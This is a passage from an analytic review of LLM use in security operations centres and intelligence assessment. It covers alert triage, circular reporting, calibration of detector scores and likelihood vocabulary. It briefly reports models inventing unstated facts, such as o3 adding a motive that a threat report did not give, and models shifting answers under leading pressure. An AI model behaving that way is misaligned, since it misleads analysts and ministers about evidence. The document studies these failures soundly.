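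A second source is a check on the first only if it has its own data on the attack. A few pairs of vendors overlapped by more than 75%, probably because they see the same data. A summary that cites both vendors in such a pair as independent confirmation would overstate the evidence.

LLMs can make it even harder to tell where information came from by filling gaps from memory. When o3 read a report that gave no motive for a group called White Rabbit, it entered "financial gain" because the group has links to known criminals. Suarez-Roman and colleagues counted such answers as errors even when they were true, since someone reading the record would wrongly assume the fact came from the report.

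### What analysts do with the tools

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of analysts using an LLM at work. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the questions, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command does. They asked for help with writing in 22%, and for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4%.

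Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. Similarly, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that practitioners consistently see AI as an aid to their work. However, the set-up at eSentire may have contributed to Singh and colleagues' finding. GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window without access to the company's security systems, and analysts were not allowed to enter confidential data, so the model lacked the case details it needed to give a reliable verdict. Use was also voluntary and very uneven, with one analyst asking about 600 of the questions.

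The study did not measure whether the answers made analysts faster or more accurate. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part, plans a follow-up with two years of data and accounts of the analysts' experience.

Thurner and colleagues' interviews, which ran until April 2026, cover newer tools. Nearly all the practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the researchers showed them, and a few admitted that they did not always check an LLM's output. One SOC manager said that after a tool has worked well for a while, people "skip the review, because it's easier", then skip it again, until the LLM is making decisions that nobody agreed to let it make. The interviews record only what people believe and are willing to admit, so they cannot show how often this happens.

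Practitioners disagreed about who benefits most from LLMs. Many thought they were most useful to junior analysts, who don't yet know the systems, while some argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's mistakes. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backup as possible data theft. Anyone who knew about the backup could dismiss the warning immediately, but a new analyst might not know about it.

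Vendors report large benefits from their own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, a Microsoft researcher, tested the company's agent for sorting suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the gain in speed came from ranking, because an analyst whose queue begins with the malicious emails finds more of them per minute even without judging any single email better.

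Bono also found that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve its malicious verdicts. The agent's more dangerous mistake is to mark a malicious email benign, because an analyst who concentrates on the top of the queue has less time to find it.

IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports another randomised trial, in which the Cloud Security Alliance compared 148 participants with and without AI help on simulated investigations. The article describes better quality, speed and accuracy with AI help. The vendor Dropzone AI supported the project but, according to the article, did not influence the content. Both trials are good reasons to run an independent one, but neither justifies cutting SOC staff. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors increasingly market autonomous SOC tools, while evidence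 of their use in practice is still limited.

### How ranking and automatic closure hide attacks

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. The same could happen in a SOC. If 1% of a rule's alerts are real, an analyst has an even chance of seeing 69 false ones in a row. After that many, the analyst feels experienced enough to close the next alert after a glance, and doing so is usually correct.

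Thurner and colleagues review research that links large numbers of false alerts to burnout and missed threats. One exception is a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which practitioners did not consider false positives a main problem and instead pointed to disagreements with management.

Ranking reduces the number of alerts analysts have to read, but it creates a different way to miss an attack. In the example shift, analysts reach about the 580th of 2,000 cases. If the model ranks a real intrusion 900th, nobody opens it. This error of omission can happen even if every analyst is alert and skilled. One engineer in the interviews worried that a ranking model would favour common threats over rare, sophisticated ones, which would put the most capable attackers' intrusions near the bottom.

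A low-ranked case stays in the queue, where an analyst might find it on a quiet day, but automatic closure removes it. Suppose a model wrongly calls 5 of every 100 attack cases benign. If analysts review every draft verdict and spot 60% of these errors, they miss two attacks in 100. If the software closes the cases itself and analysts review a random 2% of them, spotting errors at the same rate, they catch about one error in 80 and miss nearly all five attacks.

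Reviewing a small sample is also a slow way to discover that something is wrong. If 10,000 closed cases include five attacks, a 2% sample has about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

The case for closing alerts automatically is that the human review it would replace is often cursory. If tired analysts approve almost every draft and catch only 10% of the errors, 4.5 attacks in 100 still get through, and the SOC has spent thousands of hours to stop another 0.5 in 100. Security chiefs in Thurner and colleagues' study considered automation essential at their alert volumes. Analysts could also use the time saved on obvious cases to examine doubtful ones.

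An intrusion may also set off several alerts, and the SOC needs to catch only one. If an agent missed 40% of attack alerts at random, an intrusion that raised five would go undetected about 1% of the time. But the misses are unlikely to be random. An agent that closes one alert because its search came back empty will probably do the same with the next. And if software has grouped all five alerts into one case, a single wrong decision closes them all.

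A senior analyst can correct a wrong escalation, but a wrong closure may go unnoticed until the damage is discovered. Most of the practitioners therefore wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms. The security chief who had automated the traveller alerts said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Favouring false alarms means the same analysts again have to investigate some threats that aren't real.

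## How language models enter written intelligence assessments

Security analysts mostly judge events that software has already picked out for them, whereas an all-source analyst starts from a question and has to find the evidence. For example, a minister might ask on Monday whether the troops country A has massed on its border will attack country B within 30 days, and want an answer by Wednesday. The analyst's archive might hold 4,000 reports about the border, including intercepted calls, notes on satellite images, informants' reports and newspaper articles.

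*AI and expertise*, an article by Martin in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as delegation. A minister cannot sit in on another country's war council, so an intelligence service collects the information and interprets it on the minister's behalf. An analyst who gives part of the reading to an LLM delegates that part a second time, and the minister may not know which part.

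### From the question to the finished paper

Older search tools look for the words the analyst types. A tool built on a language model converts the question and each passage in the archive into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then passes the closest matches, perhaps 40 passages, to an LLM to summarise. This can find an intercepted call about "going over the river on Friday", which a keyword search for "attack" would miss. But a report that A's field hospitals have withdrawn may rank 41st because its meaning is not close enough to a question about an attack. The summary will then leave the report out, and readers will not be able to tell from the summary that it exists.

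Filtering removes duplicates and items of little relevance. For example, an agency might circulate an informant's claim in March, then reissue the report in April with half the claim withdrawn. The two texts are nearly identical, so software that merges duplicates may keep only the March version.

An LLM can translate every foreign-language item overnight, whereas a human team would have to choose a few. But small markers of doubt can be lost in translation. The Turkish verb ending *-miş*, for example, often shows that the speaker heard about or inferred an event rather than witnessed it. A translation that ignores the ending turns "the order has apparently arrived" into "the order has arrived".

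A language model's summary of a report can leave out details that analysts need to judge how reliable a claim is. The original report might read, "An informant with indirect access, whose past reporting has been mixed, said in March that the brigade might cross if the talks failed." A model asked for a one-line summary could produce "The brigade will cross if the talks fail." An analyst who reads only the summary can't see that the informant got this second-hand and has been wrong before, that the claim dates from March, or that the informant said "might".

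A short summary can also lose dissent, because it gives most of its room to what most of the reports agree on. In the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and after the invasion inspectors found no such programme. A one-sentence summary of the estimate could easily have left out the bureau's view.

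Next the analyst needs hypotheses. A may be planning an attack, bluffing to win concessions, holding an exercise, or preparing for an attack by B. To compare hypotheses, Heuer recommended analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and concentrates on evidence that could rule out a hypothesis. The troops' presence at the border fits an attack, a bluff and an exercise about equally well, so it should hardly affect the choice between them, however many reports describe it. A grid with four hypotheses and 40 reports requires 160 judgements, which is a day's work for a person, but an LLM can fill in a first version in minutes.

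A model can also add a false link to the grid. If one Colonel Petrov commands the brigade and another runs a fuel depot 500 kilometres away, a model may merge them and write that the brigade's commander has ordered extra fuel. A reader would find this more persuasive than most of the true evidence. Models also fill gaps in a record from memory, as OpenAI's o3 did when it supplied a motive that a threat report had not given.

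When the model drafts paragraphs from notes, it may change how probable a judgement sounds. Colleagues and managers then review the draft, and software can help them, for instance by checking that each judgement has a reference. The standards of PHIA (2025), the UK government's authority on intelligence assessment, require an assessment to be fully referenced and to draw on all available and relevant sources. A program can check the references using only the draft, but it would have to search the archive to check whether the draft uses all the relevant sources. If it repeated the earlier search, it would probably miss the field hospitals again.

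A junior colleague who condensed the reports by hand could make all these mistakes, but the analyst could ask that colleague what was left out and why. If the analyst asks the model, its answer can cover only the 40 passages it received. Nitzl et al. (2025), writing about military intelligence, hold that analysts must always be able to understand the information behind their assessments. In the border case, that means the analyst needs a way to trace each line of the summary to its source report, and enough time to do so.

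### One source that looks like several

An informant in country A's defence ministry tells a friendly intelligence service that A will attack. That service passes the claim to a second service, and an official leaks it to a newspaper. The archive now holds three documents that appear to confirm one another but all come from the same informant, a pattern called circular reporting.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage it can do. Say the analyst starts out thinking that an attack has a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Say also that a report like this one is three times as likely to appear if A is planning an attack as if it is not. One such report multiplies the odds by three:

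1:4 × 3 = 3:4, or about 43%

An analyst who takes the three documents for three independent reports multiplies by three each time:

1:4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:4, or about 87%

The evidence is the same in both calculations. On the second, the minister might well mobilise the army.

Circular reporting predates AI, and people sometimes catch it because two documents share an odd phrase or the same misspelt name. LLMs make it harder to catch because they reword what they summarise. They can also create circular reporting within a single office. Suppose one analyst files an AI summary of an informant's report, and a month later another analyst's search returns both the original and the summary. If a model then summarises the two documents, it may write that "multiple reports indicate" an attack, even though both come from a single report by one informant.

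The full referencing that PHIA requires helps only if someone traces the references back to their origins, because a paragraph with 12 references can rest on a single informant. Software could count original reports instead of documents if each claim kept the identifier of the report it first came from, and if the archive marked AI summaries so that searches did not treat them as new evidence. This would catch circular reporting inside the office, but would not reliably catch it between the two services, because services hide their informants' identities even from each other and may describe the same person differently.

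Commercial threat reports have the same problem when two vendors draw on the same data, but a security team can read both reports and ask the vendors about their sources. An all-source analyst is often not allowed to know who the informant is.

### What the agencies use in late 2026

In a speech in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts, but it will help draft key judgments". Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because the key judgements give an assessment's conclusions. They are the few sentences at the top, and a busy minister may read nothing else. Ellis also said the tools would edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for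 analysts to review. He forecast that CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

According to the same speech, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes the report as written with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One's account does not identify the report's subject or readers, or say whether anyone checked the text. "Intelligence report" can mean a write-up of material from one source, such as a single intercepted call, or a finished assessment that weighs many sources. Using software for the write-up is a convenience, but software that produces the finished assessment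 has taken over the analyst's central task. The public accounts do not establish which kind of report the CIA produced.

The CIA's director wants to move quickly. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promised that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went. He added that only people can decide which path to follow.

Machine-made products from NGA, the satellite-imagery agency, already circulate at the highest levels of government. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency labels them with a standard notice containing the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The notice distinguishes between software that interpreted the image and software that only sent the product out. Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, said that commanders and the president need this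 to ask further questions. Much of this work is object detection, so it doesn't show that NGA lets LLMs write assessments. In May 2026, Whitworth's successor, Michelle Bredenkamp, said that NGA was finishing a plan for becoming an "AI first organization", as Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reports. In September, the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was still predicting that AI would do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

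By 2023, British analysts had software that could search and summarise government and outside reports, though LLMs were not yet in general use among them. In May 2026 the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, said that AI can help spies translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks", according to Arab News' *UK cyberspying chief calls AI ‘an unstoppable force’ and warns about Russia*. Both uses come well before anyone writes a judgement.

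GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to examine whether senior officials can judge the limits of intelligence that AI has helped to produce. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent seven months working with assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. According to the UK government's summary, AI may worsen the uncertainty already present in intelligence assessment, but refusing to use it would be a missed opportunity and could make assessments less valuable.

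Less information is public about Australia. According to IGIS (2026), the country's intelligence watchdog does not use AI in its own oversight work but has begun to explore doing so, which does not show whether the agencies it oversees use AI. The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next*, from a Canberra think tank, reports that senior readers still typically receive intelligence on paper, in much the same form as in the 1950s. They cannot click through from a printed page to a claim's source to find a caveat left out during drafting.

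### Pfaff's argument that the analyst becomes an arbiter

Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the US National Intelligence University, argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI differs in kind from agencies' earlier tools. New sensors and faster computers gave analysts more material, but people still did the reasoning. A language model can propose hypotheses, find patterns and build a narrative, which Pfaff thinks makes it a co-author of the analysis.

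A language model can shape an assessment before the analyst has read anything. Suppose our analyst asks a model to outline a paper on the border crisis. The outline has sections on A's military readiness, its motives and the likely date, all of which aim to explain a possible attack. None covers the possibility that the troops are there because A's president fears a coup in the capital. Even if the analyst rejects every sentence the model later writes, the paper may still answer the question as the model framed it.

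Pfaff also expects the text itself to cause problems. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Models may also steer analysts towards the most common reading of events, when good practice calls for dissent and devil's advocates. Junior analysts who consult a model spend less time arguing with a mentor, which may weaken their skills. Analysts who are short of time may accept the model's text uncritically. The analyst's job changes from interpreting the evidence to choosing among the model's interpretations.

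Her five recommendations are these:

1. Agencies should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts that produced them.
2. They should enforce the methods that keep human reasoning central, such as formal dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis.
3. They should combine several AI models with human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on one answer.
4. They should teach analysts about invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
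5. They should keep audit logs and review past cases to find out when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

The article is a short research note with no experimental data. To support the claim that AI cannot think, Pfaff cites the output a model gives when asked, which states that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. Such output is poor evidence either way, but her worry about analysts does not depend on it, because a machine that reasoned very well could frame a question just as narrowly.

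An older psychology experiment that Heuer recounts supports the point about framing. An arbitrary starting figure pulled people's estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The participants were not analysts and did not use AI, but if a meaningless number can move an estimate, a fluent outline presumably could too. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues for teaching analysts about AI errors, and says they need basic AI literacy rather than a model builder's training. That seems right, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that such teaching would be enough, because warning people about anchoring did not reliably prevent it.

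The evidence fits Pfaff's point about mainstream readings less well. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis, first under neutral conditions and then with pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the ones that changed their answers most easily under pressure. An analyst could apply such pressure unintentionally by asking "What shows that A will attack?" instead of "Will A attack?" The model's draft would then look like a second opinion but lean towards what the analyst already believed, whether or not that was the common view.

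This finding weakens the third recommendation. Three models that receive the same leading question may all be biased toward the same answer, and their agreement would then reflect the question more than the facts about A's army. Asking each model to argue for a different hypothesis would be a better test. The finding is also a warning to agencies that choose a model by its benchmark scores, since the top scorer may be the easiest to lead.

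It is harder to say whether working analysts defer to AI text. Microsoft's threat-intelligence experts corrected many errors in the drafts they reviewed, while some of the SOC staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues admitted to skipping checks, but neither group was writing assessments for ministers. The US Air Force asked the research organisation RAND how it should use AI to make sense of intelligence. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) examined the risks of a hypothetical system. They conclude that analysts can anticipate many errors if they know the limits of a system's training data, and they advise the service to plan for the loss of skill. They also advise it to take account of "tool fatigue" and choose a few tools that fit the way analysts already work. The advice is sensible and draws on study of the job, but an analysis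 of a hypothetical system doesn't measure how often tired analysts approve bad paragraphs.

*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compared how well people and language models worked out possible terrorist activity from 10 documents. The researchers scored how well the models extracted relevant facts and whether their hypotheses matched an answer key. The human results came from an earlier study of non-experts recruited online, who did not use a model. Neither score measures whether a caveat was lost. An experiment on Pfaff's claims would need trained analysts, half of them with a model, and a set of reports that included a planted dissenting source.

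### The case for using the models

In the border case, the analyst has about 16 working hours before Wednesday, enough to read 320 of the 4,000 reports (8%) at three minutes each, with no time left to write. Without AI, the analyst would most likely miss the report on the field hospitals. A model that can read every report therefore has to be compared with an analyst who reads 8% of them and whose choice of which to read reflects a guess about the answer.

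SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of an American and an Australian think tank, looked for uses of generative AI in every part of an analyst's work. Supporters of analysts working with models hope that the models will widen the search, suggest hypotheses that nobody in the office has thought of and counter the biases that Heuer described. There is some evidence that models can widen the search, since Microsoft's threat-report system flagged a detail about hijacked routers that the human expert had overlooked.

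A language model can narrow or widen an analyst's view, depending on what the analyst asks for. If the analyst asks it to "summarise the evidence for an attack", the answer will probably never mention the field hospitals, but if the analyst asks it to "find anything A would not do if it were about to attack", they could be at the top of the list. An analyst who writes down the four hypotheses before asking the model for a fifth is less likely to anchor on the model's list. These steps don't take long, but people in a hurry will be tempted to ask for the summary.

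*Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, an article in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, recommends using language models as a "co-pilot". It accepts that models invent things and introduce bias, but argues that they can give busy analysts more time to apply their expertise and their "sense of reality". Analysts benefit in this way only if they keep the time saved. If a model saves six hours and a manager uses them to assign two more papers, the analyst has less time to check each one than before.

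The Strategist's *Australia’s intelligence community can’t meet the AI age with an analogue product* (2026) warns that intelligence will lose influence if it arrives too slowly or in the wrong form. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, fears that the US agencies could become obsolete without noticing. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), from the same journal, proposes a system that collects, analyses and distributes intelligence simultaneously in real time. Ministers would get warnings sooner, but a constantly changing assessment would have no final draft, which is the stage at which a reviewer can now ask what happened to a dissenting report.

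The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the more promising suggestion that AI tools could record the alternative hypotheses an analyst considers and the doubts about each source as the work proceeds, in a form that others can search and audit. Analysts usually leave these out of the finished document because recording them all takes too long. The minister will not read 160 judgements about which report fits which hypothesis, but a reviewer who questions the sentence "The brigade will cross if the talks fail" could trace it to an informant with indirect access who said "might" in March.

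## How confidence, evidence and explanations are shown to the operator

A display can omit a model's uncertainty as easily as a summary can omit an informant's "might". If a vision model finds a shape at the edge of a wood and gives it a score of 0.87 for "missile launcher", the screen's designer decides whether and in what form the operator sees that score.

### One score shown four ways

| Display | What a reader is likely to infer | What the display hides |
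|---|---|---|
| Red box, no number | There is a launcher here | Whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99 |
| "87%" | The chance of a launcher is 87% | Whether anyone has compared such scores with the truth |
| "Likely launcher" | It is probably a launcher | The number, and whether a person or a program chose the word |
| First in a list of ten | This is the one to deal with first | The gap to second place, and whether any of the ten is real |

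If the display draws a red box around every detection that scores above 0.5, a doubtful 0.51 looks the same as a near-certain 0.99. The red also suggests danger, although the model has only compared shapes. A ranked list always has something at the top, so even if ten candidates all score between 0.20 and 0.30, the best of them still looks like a finding.

A percentage gives the operator more information, but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence figures for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident system had already "double-checked". An operator who assumes the same of an 87% score has little reason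 to open the image and check it.

The researchers also showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Many of the answers carried a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a signal that contained no information affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects are small, and the participants were rating a screenshot with nothing at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence of how far an operator would act on such a signal.

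### What a score of 0.87 is worth

A detector's score comes from a formula that squeezes the model's internal total into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up for objects that labellers marked as launchers, but nothing in that process guarantees that 87 of every 100 objects scoring 0.87 will be launchers. To find out, someone has to check past detections against what was really there. Suppose a team checks 600, with these invented results:

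| Score | Detections checked | Real launchers | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.60 | 300 | 96 | 32% |
| About 0.87 | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| About 0.97 | 100 | 91 | 91% |

A detection that this model scores at 0.87 has a 62% chance of being correct. The gaps between the scores and the actual rates of correct detections are 28, 25 and 6 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each row, is called the expected calibration error and is about 23 points. The team can correct the display without retraining the model by showing 62% wherever the model outputs 0.87.

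The correction holds only where launchers are about as common as they were in the check. If the unit moves to an area where launchers are a fifth as common, the correct figure falls from 62% to about 25%, but the screen does not show the change.

The precision of the figure also depends on the number of checked cases. With 200 detections, ordinary sampling error puts the true figure between about 55% and 69%. With 20, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists ranges among the ways to state uncertainty, alongside exact values and phrases. A display could print the range, which is harder to take in at a glance but would show a commander how much testing the number is based on.

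A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 2% of vehicles are launchers, a model that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles. A weak detector can still help if its output reflects its uncertainty. According to van Gerwen and colleagues, systems with an accuracy of around 30% were more actionable for officers planning searches for roadside bombs in Iraq than a more accurate crime-prediction system was in Washington, because the weaker systems took uncertainty into account.

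Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, and the format affects how well that confidence matches their accuracy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) tested several formats and found that the match was generally worse when models had to give a single figure, such as 0.95, instead of choosing from a set of ranges. A single figure from a chatbot may therefore deserve less trust than a range.

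### The official vocabulary of likelihood

Intelligence agencies mostly state probabilities in words. US analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, set out in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
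|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

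Both systems separate likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. PHIA's ratings of high, moderate and low confidence depend on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The US directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

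The US National Intelligence University wrote NIU (2024) in 2019, and the government released it five years later. The paper reports that neither analysts nor their readers were sure what a confidence level conveyed, that agencies used different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the likelihood scale, and proposes reducing its seven bands to four.

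According to an article published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976 but later dropped them. Research that van Gerwen and colleagues review gives some support for using numbers. People read words such as "likely" differently even when they are given definitions, and they estimated probabilities better from numbers, with or without words, than from words alone. Analysts who used numbers generally made more accurate and less risky judgements, although less experienced analysts became overconfident.

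PHIA prefers words to numbers for expressing probability because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That makes sense for a judgement about a president's intentions, but it is a poor reason to hide how often a detector was right when tested on thousands of images.

### Translating a machine score into words

Software that looks up a score of 0.87 in the US table prints "very likely". If the calibrated probability is 62%, the correct term is "likely", which is one band lower. A reader who sees only the printed term cannot notice the error.

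Even a calibrated score may not be the probability that the report needs to give. The detector estimates the chance that the object is a launcher, while the commander wants to know whether a working launcher is about to fire. Suppose the detector's score is 0.62, and 70% of objects that look like real launchers in this area are working ones, while the rest are decoys or wrecks. The chance of a working launcher is then 0.62 × 0.70, or about 43%. A US analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sound like different findings. The chance that a working launcher is about to fire is lower still.

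"High confidence" is also confusing because engineers and intelligence analysts use it differently. An engineer would call a detection with a score of 0.97 high-confidence. In an intelligence assessment, the phrase means that the judgement has a strong basis. A single image from terrain the model has never seen is a weak basis, so an analyst might assign low confidence to a detection that the software labels "high confidence". Security teams can make the same mistake, since the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, uses the seven US bands and a separate confidence level in its threat reports, as its *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* explains.

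When a language model reads the finished report, it may change the meaning again. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models turned probability words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' own estimates of how likely the statement was distorted the result. If a source calls an attack "likely" but the model rates an attack as improbable, the model may record a lower number than the source intended. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method for the reverse step, turning a model's confidence into a phrase chosen according to how people interpret it. That helps readers recover the model's number, but the number still needs checking against real outcomes.

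### What senior British officials wanted to know

The CETaS study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation examined what happens when AI outputs reach the top of government. Its researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using fictitious results from a machine-learning classifier.

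The officials questioned the AI results much harder than they normally questioned other intelligence. They all disliked outputs that nobody could interpret and asked for corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, and thought its results could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action without other evidence. The minority who asked how the developers had trained and tested the model led the discussion, and others stopped taking part. One official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

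CETaS made six recommendations:

1. PHIA should write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to tell readers that AI was used.
2. Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need.
4. Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in AI.
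5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI.
6. The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment.

The study also proposes that analysts simplify the technical detail by reducing a model's error rates and other measures to its accuracy and its past consistency. They would combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would influence the choice of Yardstick term and confidence level. A minister can absorb one rating, but it doesn't show why a model was marked low. A model that performs well in most places but fails in forests might get the same rating as one that is mediocre everywhere, though only the first would be safe to use in a desert. The difference would appear only in the detail available on request.

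Most participants thought that a final report usually needs to say no more about AI than that it was used. But in the exercise, the officials scrutinised the results closely because they knew a classifier had produced them, and they would have less reason to question the same result if it appeared as "highly likely" in an ordinary paragraph. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study expressly excluded operational and tactical decisions, so its findings may not apply to a targeting officer who has ninety seconds to decide.

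In March 2025, eleven months after the study appeared, PHIA published its guidance on explaining uncertainty. It does not mention AI, so it lacks the standard wording and disclosure threshold that CETaS had recommended, though agencies may have internal rules. The US directive does not mention AI either, but it requires analysts to describe the quality of their data and methods, presumably including any model they use. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US national laboratory PNNL, examines how systems built on large general-purpose models should express uncertainty to analysts.

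### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is meant to help the operator judge a particular output. To show which features affected the model's score, software can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. If hiding a long tube on the vehicle cuts the score from 0.87 to 0.40 and hiding the trees changes nothing, the display colours the tube. This can expose a model that relies on the background, because the display would colour the trees instead. But if the model has mistaken a lorry carrying a pipe for a launcher, the highlight will fall on the pipe, just as it would on a real missile tube.

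The simple network detector adds up surprise scores, so the highlighting shows exactly how much each feature contributed to the total. A late login from abroad with a large upload scored 24.6, and the upload contributed 10.0 of that. The analyst knows why the software flagged the session, but still has to find out whether the employee is travelling.

A display of similar cases shows past images or alerts that the model treats as close matches, with their labels. The operator can compare them with the new case by eye. The comparison misleads if the old labels are wrong, or if even the closest match is not very close.

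Written reasons might read "eight-wheeled chassis, long cylindrical load, parked under cover". A language model can write this after a separate detector has computed the score, so it may not describe how the detector reached that score. Source links take the operator to the original video, log entry or report. Unlike written reasons, a link leads directly to evidence that exists independently of the model, but following it takes time. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed valued links as proof but admitted they might not open them when in a hurry.

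### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested written reasons on 240 people who judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments.

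Written reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the two assessments raised acceptance of correct advice by about five percentage points, but overrides of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, a larger drop than with written reasons.

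Showing people the two assessments did harm when the assessments agreed. People then overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they did not see the assessments, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was no more reliable when the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same underlying model, so their agreement was weak confirmation, much like two reports from one informant. When people saw the assessments disagree, they behaved as if they had not seen them.

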